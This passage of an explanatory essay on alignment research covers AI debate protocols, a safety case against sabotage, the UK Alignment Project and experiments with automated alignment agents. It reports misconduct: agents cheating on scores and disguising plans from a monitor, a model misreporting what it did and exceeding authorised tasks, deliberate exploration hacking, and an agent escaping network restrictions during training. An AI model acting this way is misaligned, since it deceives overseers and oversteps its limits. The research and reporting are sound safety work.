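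Irving and colleagues described the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays practical as questions get longer. On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes a solution and H only checks it, H can settle the questions in NP, which include many puzzles that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. In a debate about a question *q*, Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H accepts her case:

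∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here ∃ means "there is a statement" and ∀ means "for every reply". With polynomially many rounds, formulas of this kind cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of times the judge needs to consult the transcript grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

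These theorems assume both sides play perfectly. Bob could pick the false half each time only because he knew the true counts. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for real debates on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said experiments would have to show where it holds.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Some lies are hard to refute even for a debater who knows they are lies. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge secret primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs the test and knows that one of her ten statements is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and a widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

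If Bob guesses, he has a one in ten chance of choosing the false statement. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more, and he has to guess again. After five rounds, he exposes her in only one debate in 100,000. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can make this argument without being any more capable than Bob.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't solve the problem by siding with whoever doubts a long argument, because a dishonest Bob can also claim that a sound one has a mistake somewhere. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people, so it isn't limited to cryptography.

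In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules that avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impractical, because an AI may reach its answer by a short calculation that no person could judge, while the version a person could judge is far too long for the AI to write.

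### Giving probabilities instead of finding flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
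4. The next round is about that subclaim. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining statement is true.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. The rules also compare Bob's estimate for a claim with his later estimates for its parts, and penalize him if they are inconsistent.

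Bob can answer the argument about factors by saying that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then rejects Alice's conclusion completely, even though he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Because she can't tell which subclaim is false, if a judge could check her pick, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero.

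A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by exposing him. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments in which small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε.

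For the argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. Another argument might conclude that most of 12 studies find that a drug works, because eight of them do. Bob has to overturn two of the eight to change that conclusion. If he spreads his doubts evenly, he is 25 percentage points off on each of the eight, so ρ is 4.

The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. Needing 100,000 debates is no better than guessing was against the argument about factors. Many mathematical proofs are this fragile, because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

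They proved that an honest Alice wins on average, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it correctly. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. So the protocol shouldn't reward bad arguments, though it may reject some good ones. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice does as well as she can against a Bob who adapts to her, nearly all her answers are correct.

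The result is an important advance, but it is less practical than this summary suggests. Bob needs only "comparable" effort to Alice's, but the bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for 12. The bound is only an upper limit, so he may need much less. Still, the protocol takes the least effort with few subclaims at a time, while the drug example is stable because it has many pieces of evidence. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't establish that training will find him.

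The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. Buhl and colleagues had built their argument around this protocol before the first version came out.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

The newest experiments moderately support debate when people are the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports five studies with 507 people on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. The share of correct judgements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and less confident people gained more. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 1.0), so it is hardly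 any evidence that the benefit carries over to them.

In more than 40 experiments with weaker AI models as judges, some models improved significantly and others got worse. Most showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges, who were still wrong about two times in five. The models' results matter for the safety case because human time is expensive, and Buhl and colleagues expect a model that imitates people to judge most debates.

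Another October paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), uses a single AI instead of two debaters. A verifier restores the AI to an earlier state before each question, so it can't remember what it has just answered. The tests were a proof of concept. In the largest, proving an answer took about 60 times as much work as calculating it, and the problems were simple enough that the verifier could have estimated the answer without the AI's help.

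*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) studies debate as a source of training rewards, which is how the safety case would use it. It also summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games. In that study, debate caught the stronger AI most often for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the AI, but every method did worse as the AI improved, which is a concern for any plan to oversee AIs far more capable than their judges.

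Experiments from 2023 and 2024 mostly compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI, which argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate. This comparison somewhat favours debate, because nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues add that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text that only they could read, but that the benefit had not carried over to cases where the judge had the same information. An AI that reasons better than its judge would create such a case. Most of these experiments also used short debates that hardly divided claims into subclaims, so they barely tested the part of debate that the theorems describe.

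In the original 2018 experiment, two AIs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier that could not see the rest. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% with it. The AIs could not falsify the pixels they revealed, which made judging much easier than weighing an argument in words.

### What the theorems take for granted

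In the mathematics of prover-estimator debate, the human judge is an oracle whose answers are true by definition. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of their argument to secure. If judges make random mistakes, honest debaters still win more often than they lose, so training still favours honesty. But if judges are usually wrong about a certain kind of claim, training rewards false answers about such claims, just as it rewards flattery. Researchers can measure such errors in mathematics, where they know the right answers, but people who judge proofs well may judge research plans badly.

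Good judges can also be misled if they see only the last step. Suppose Alice argues that a training method is "safe", defining the word in one subclaim as "never crashes" and in another as "never deceives its users". Each subclaim may be true by its own definition, so a judge who sees only one has no reason to object, and the false conclusion stands. Debate may also reject good advice about what to study next, because experienced researchers often know which project will work without being able to argue for it step by step.

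*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes the judge's mistakes in its guarantee, which depends on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim when a person carries it out properly, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. This turns a vague worry about human judgement into two quantities that can be measured. For example, if the rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim gets through one round at most 40% of the time, and through five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. The five-round calculation fails if the same confusion misleads people in every round.

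Another problem is that an AI learns only from the moves it tries during training. If it deliberately avoids a strong counterargument to keep it hidden from people, training can't reinforce that counterargument. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They need a guarantee that the AI isn't forgoing a lot of reward, and they don't know how to get one. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls. But if Bob were also holding back, her reward would stay the same.

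They consider this problem better defined than the question of whether an AI is "scheming", because reward is measurable and scheming is hard to define. That seems right, but nobody can measure the reward for moves an AI has never made, so researchers still have to agree on what evidence would be good enough.

The last two claims in the safety case depend on the setting. Every few steps, the company retrains the AI on debates about what it has just done, to cover new situations that earlier tests could not. Mistakes must then be harmless until the next round of training. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the AI makes each mistake as damaging as it can, and ask how many mistakes it would need to succeed at sabotage.

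Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But an AI that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth also has an error rate of 1%. Its sabotage would succeed once in every 100 runs, unless retraining stopped it partway. The company therefore needs to limit the errors within each run as well as the average across runs.

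The separate runs must also be unable to coordinate. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign, because the agents behind it were supposed to be isolated too.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with an initial £15 million to pay outside researchers to work on problems like these. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

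By 20 February 2026, when the UK government announced the first grants, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so about one in 13 succeeded. The government described the £27 million as the amount available through the fund, which planned a second round for the summer, although Griffin writes that the 60 projects share all of it.

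Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects also get computing time. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields. Most of these are relevant to gaps in the safety case. For instance, complexity theorists can study the rules of debate, and cognitive scientists can study the judges.

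The Project states its two main problems in plain English: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. *The Alignment Project*, the official call for applications from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), invites applications from people who have never considered the subject. This is a larger version of the approach Dario Amodei recommended to MIRI in 2013. Yudkowsky replied then that outsiders can rarely make such problems precise alone, and AISI partly allows for this by offering help from its own researchers.

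Neither question is well-posed, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the Project's advisers, has said that much more research is needed to make the goals concrete. The longer agenda contains more specific questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of these concern debate and other ways of overseeing capable AIs, and says that AISI wants to describe other areas in as much detail. The number of questions on a topic therefore partly reflects what AISI's researchers already knew, and is a poor guide to how much of the problem that topic covers.

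In early October 2026 the first grants were less than eight months old, too recent to judge by their results. The correction to the prover-estimator theorem is an example of what the Project hopes for, since it came from three theorists at universities in California and Texas. But the paper lists other funders for two of them. Irving has left AISI for Resolution, a new nonprofit that describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail".

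### Whether the parts add up

Buhl and colleagues explain more fully than any earlier list how the parts of the problem fit together. Muehlhauser's list and the 2016 lists named problems without showing what would follow from solving them. In a safety case, every result supports a particular claim, and readers can see which claims fail without it. The error in the theorem shows that the mathematical steps are also well-posed, because its authors could agree that the original proof was wrong and the new one was right. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how much systematic human error would be acceptable.

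The format also helps with coverage, because a safety argument has to include a reason to believe its list of dangers is complete. Buhl and colleagues state such claims, but they support them with expert review and attempts to find further problems, which can miss the same dangers the original writers missed. They work through the argument only for sabotage and leave malicious code and escape from the datacentre to similar arguments. The copy that answers questions needs its own argument, and so does the use of both copies together.

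*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases from a safety engineering perspective. Engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system at release. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who wrote their argument before the system existed and let it influence the training. But they started from a training method and asked what would make it safe, whereas an engineer would more likely start from the possible accidents.

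The argument covers only part of friendly AI. Buhl and colleagues say it fails in high-stakes settings, where one mistake could be catastrophic and retraining would come too late, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in such settings. They hope people can use earlier, safer systems to do the research needed for later ones.

Several of the parts are hard to work on separately. Better exploration helps only if the judges reward the right answers, since an AI that explores thoroughly will also find ways to mislead them. The rules of debate pose a similar problem. Some versions let a debater cross-examine its opponent about how it used a word elsewhere in the argument, which exposes shifting definitions. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments but has no cross-examination, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave combining the strengths of different protocols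 to future work.

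## Handing subproblems to AI researchers, 2026

The Alignment Project pays people to work on definite subproblems. If the subproblems are definite enough, AI systems should be able to work on some of them too. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried this several times in 2026. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) presented an agent that reduced known faults in language models, such as sycophancy and political bias. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

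In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten alignment failures. They first titled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then changed it to the more cautious *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate, because the agents could work only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure.

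### Ten failures and a score

The agents tried to fix failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a model with plenty of room to improve and withheld one test from the agents.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Longer conversations with repeated pushback |
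| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick | An unfamiliar kind of trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | Text games not used before |
| Deception | Says something that contradicts its own belief when pressed | New incentives to deceive |
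| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Text games in which reward conflicts with ethics |
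| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a survey of the literature, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

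The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed. If a perfect result is 1, for example, going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares. Shares of 50%, 50% and 4% give a score of 22%, although their ordinary average is 35%. If the result on any benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero, so a method can't win by doing well on a single test.

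A method also had to pass a check on the model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly weak, because a method failed only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is hard to explain a drop in all ten as chance.

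### What the agents tried

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, mostly variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers from situations where it had not flattered the user. For power seeking, 95% used pairs of better and worse outputs, much like the comparisons used in training from human feedback.

Some of this work was careful, as the best method for reducing deception shows. A model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but still go along with a passage that says it is Sydney. Training it to correct such passages might teach it to contradict everything it reads. The agent therefore paired each false passage with a true one that was otherwise identical, and trained the model to correct the first and continue the second. To do both, the model had to respond to whether the statement was true.

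This method closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the human researchers' ideas. For sycophancy, the best method closed only 26.4% of the gap, so "mitigate" in the title covers results from a nearly complete fix to a modest improvement.

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with fewer options to see what mattered. When the agents could write any example answers they liked but could only train the model to imitate them, they closed at most 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, they reached 18.7%. This suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

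### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that passed the capability check and scored above zero, and on those four the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

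Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had the same random noise in their scores, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The hidden tests show that the agents' improvements were not just luck, but it's still unknown how well the people would have done with 150 attempts. For deception, the best human idea worked in the same basic way as the agents' winner, by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

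The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. They may not need much direction either. In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from, and these runs did about as well as 30 runs without one. But people had already chosen the failures, inspected the benchmarks by hand and decided how to combine the scores. This preparation is a large part of what MIRI and others had found difficult about dividing up friendly AI.

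### Whether the fixes carried over

For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's result on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, a program in which one AI invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour and another rates the worst thing the model does from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

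The improvement in these audits varied widely. For prompt injection, the average rating in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the winning method had done well on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well in the audit as the winner. Beyond a certain point, the agents may have been improving benchmark scores without making the model more honest, but Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to be sure.

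The danger was much greater with a single benchmark. In one experiment, the agents saw only one test of prompt injection, and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse. The planner in the earlier example exploited its scorer similarly. Using several benchmarks helps, but somebody has to know which forms a failure can take.

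A second monitor found that agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a winning method. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the AI that confirmed each case was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might hide its cheating better.

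They also tried having one model align a slightly more capable successor, which is closer to what an AI company might want. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for so little data, but the agent was now trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

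### Research that nobody can score automatically

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. An agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. People who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

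The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result, although nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

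The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six ways of detecting a shift and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. One reviewer called this "proof by example", because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

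AI reviewers read the agents' drafts repeatedly and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. They gave serious and minor objections similar weight.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the main organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and found similar problems, so the result doesn't depend on one model. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

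### Why the results differ

The agents in both main experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one group succeeded and the other failed. The clearest difference is in the feedback. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every attempt, so they could drop a method that scored 10% for one that scored 20%. An agent writing a paper had to decide for itself whether a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong, the data were poor or the test was too small.

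The standards also differed, because a training method could win with familiar techniques if it raised the score, while a conference paper has to contribute something new. AI judges rated the originality of the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking at about 40 out of 100, close to their ratings of the human ideas. The contrast may therefore come partly from requiring originality, and not only from the lack of a score.

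The AI reviewers correctly rejected both papers, which is encouraging. But they had no good paper to judge, so the experiment can't show whether they recognise quality or reject nearly everything. Researchers could turn the reviews into a score and train agents to raise it, but if the reviewers merely disliked certain weaknesses, the agents could learn to hide those weaknesses, as language models learn to please their raters.

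### Carlsmith's distinction

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith had similarly distinguished conceptual alignment research from research with clear feedback. Research with clear feedback tries to improve a numerical score or tests ideas by experiment, as other sciences do. Neither experiments nor formal methods such as proofs help much in judging the results of conceptual research, which includes many of the philosophical questions that Wei Dai raises.

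Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by how much original thought it takes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he gives Einstein's theory of relativity as an example of work that would not count. It was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but scientists could check it with mathematics and observations.

One commenter thought this understated how much ordinary science relies on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The commenter thought one experiment rested on a false assumption and measured something else. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that scientists could probably test the explanation once someone suggested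 it.

The example also applies to the ten failures. A benchmark for deception may measure something slightly different, and an agent could raise the score for days without anyone noticing the mismatch. Higher scores would not reveal it, but a different kind of test might.

People can also judge conceptual work by whether its arguments are consistent, plausible and in line with what is already known. Another commenter thought that some people are very good at this, but that science doesn't have to rely on everyone agreeing with them, because scientists who are doubted can collect more evidence until the case is overwhelming. Philosophers usually can't, so bad ideas survive and the people who hold them may go on to hire others who agree.

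Carlsmith thinks that people have a decent record of evaluating work in biology, physics and computer science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that most resembles those fields. The record is worse in philosophy and in predicting the future. An AI's success in other fields gives people strong reason to trust its philosophy only if it reasons about both in the same way. Carlsmith therefore wants automated researchers to improve methods for checking both the work itself and the process that produced it.

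This is a sensible order of work, because agents would start on problems with clear feedback and use the results to make other problems easier to judge. One commenter pointed out that although a person can usually check a specific omission that an AI finds in an analysis, they would still have no similar way to confirm an AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that people face a similar problem whenever they try to get the best ideas out of an AI, including ideas for more efficient models. That is true, but overlooking a danger could be much worse than overlooking an idea for a more efficient model, which costs some money.

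*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how automating alignment research could lead to disaster even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. An automated programme could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model, whereas they would know if the programme had simply failed to find a solution.

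Companies eventually find out whether a more capable AI model earns money, but alignment research has no such check. Carlsmith accepts that this may well make capability research easier to automate. Chen and colleagues have a related worry that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so each test of a fix would also take days. Their own agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train.

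### GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026, deception was a well-known failure that several public benchmarks measured. Even so, on 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

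Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes the model's progress on another problem, "model laziness", in which an AI stops trying when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An agent that pushes through every obstacle may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Training against laziness can therefore make overstepping worse, even though a list of faults would show them as separate.

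According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026), OpenAI did not yet know why the model had become worse in these respects and planned to investigate. The decision shows that a leading developer could not assume a new model would be at least as honest as the last one. The UK AI Security Institute had found a similar pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI's decision has little bearing on the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found, which came from another company's research and mostly involved far smaller models.

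More hopefully, OpenAI's tests detected the problem before release, and the company gave up a planned launch because of it. This fits Wei Dai's view that companies are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem in it. But tests can only catch failures that somebody thought to test for, and these tests come too late to prevent anything that happens during training.

In one such incident, on 20 September, an agent using a different OpenAI model got through a gap in the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

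Safety cases could cover training as well as deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it. To make such a case for the September run, OpenAI would have needed an argument about what an agent could do if the network restrictions failed, and how much harm it could cause in the hours before somebody stopped it.
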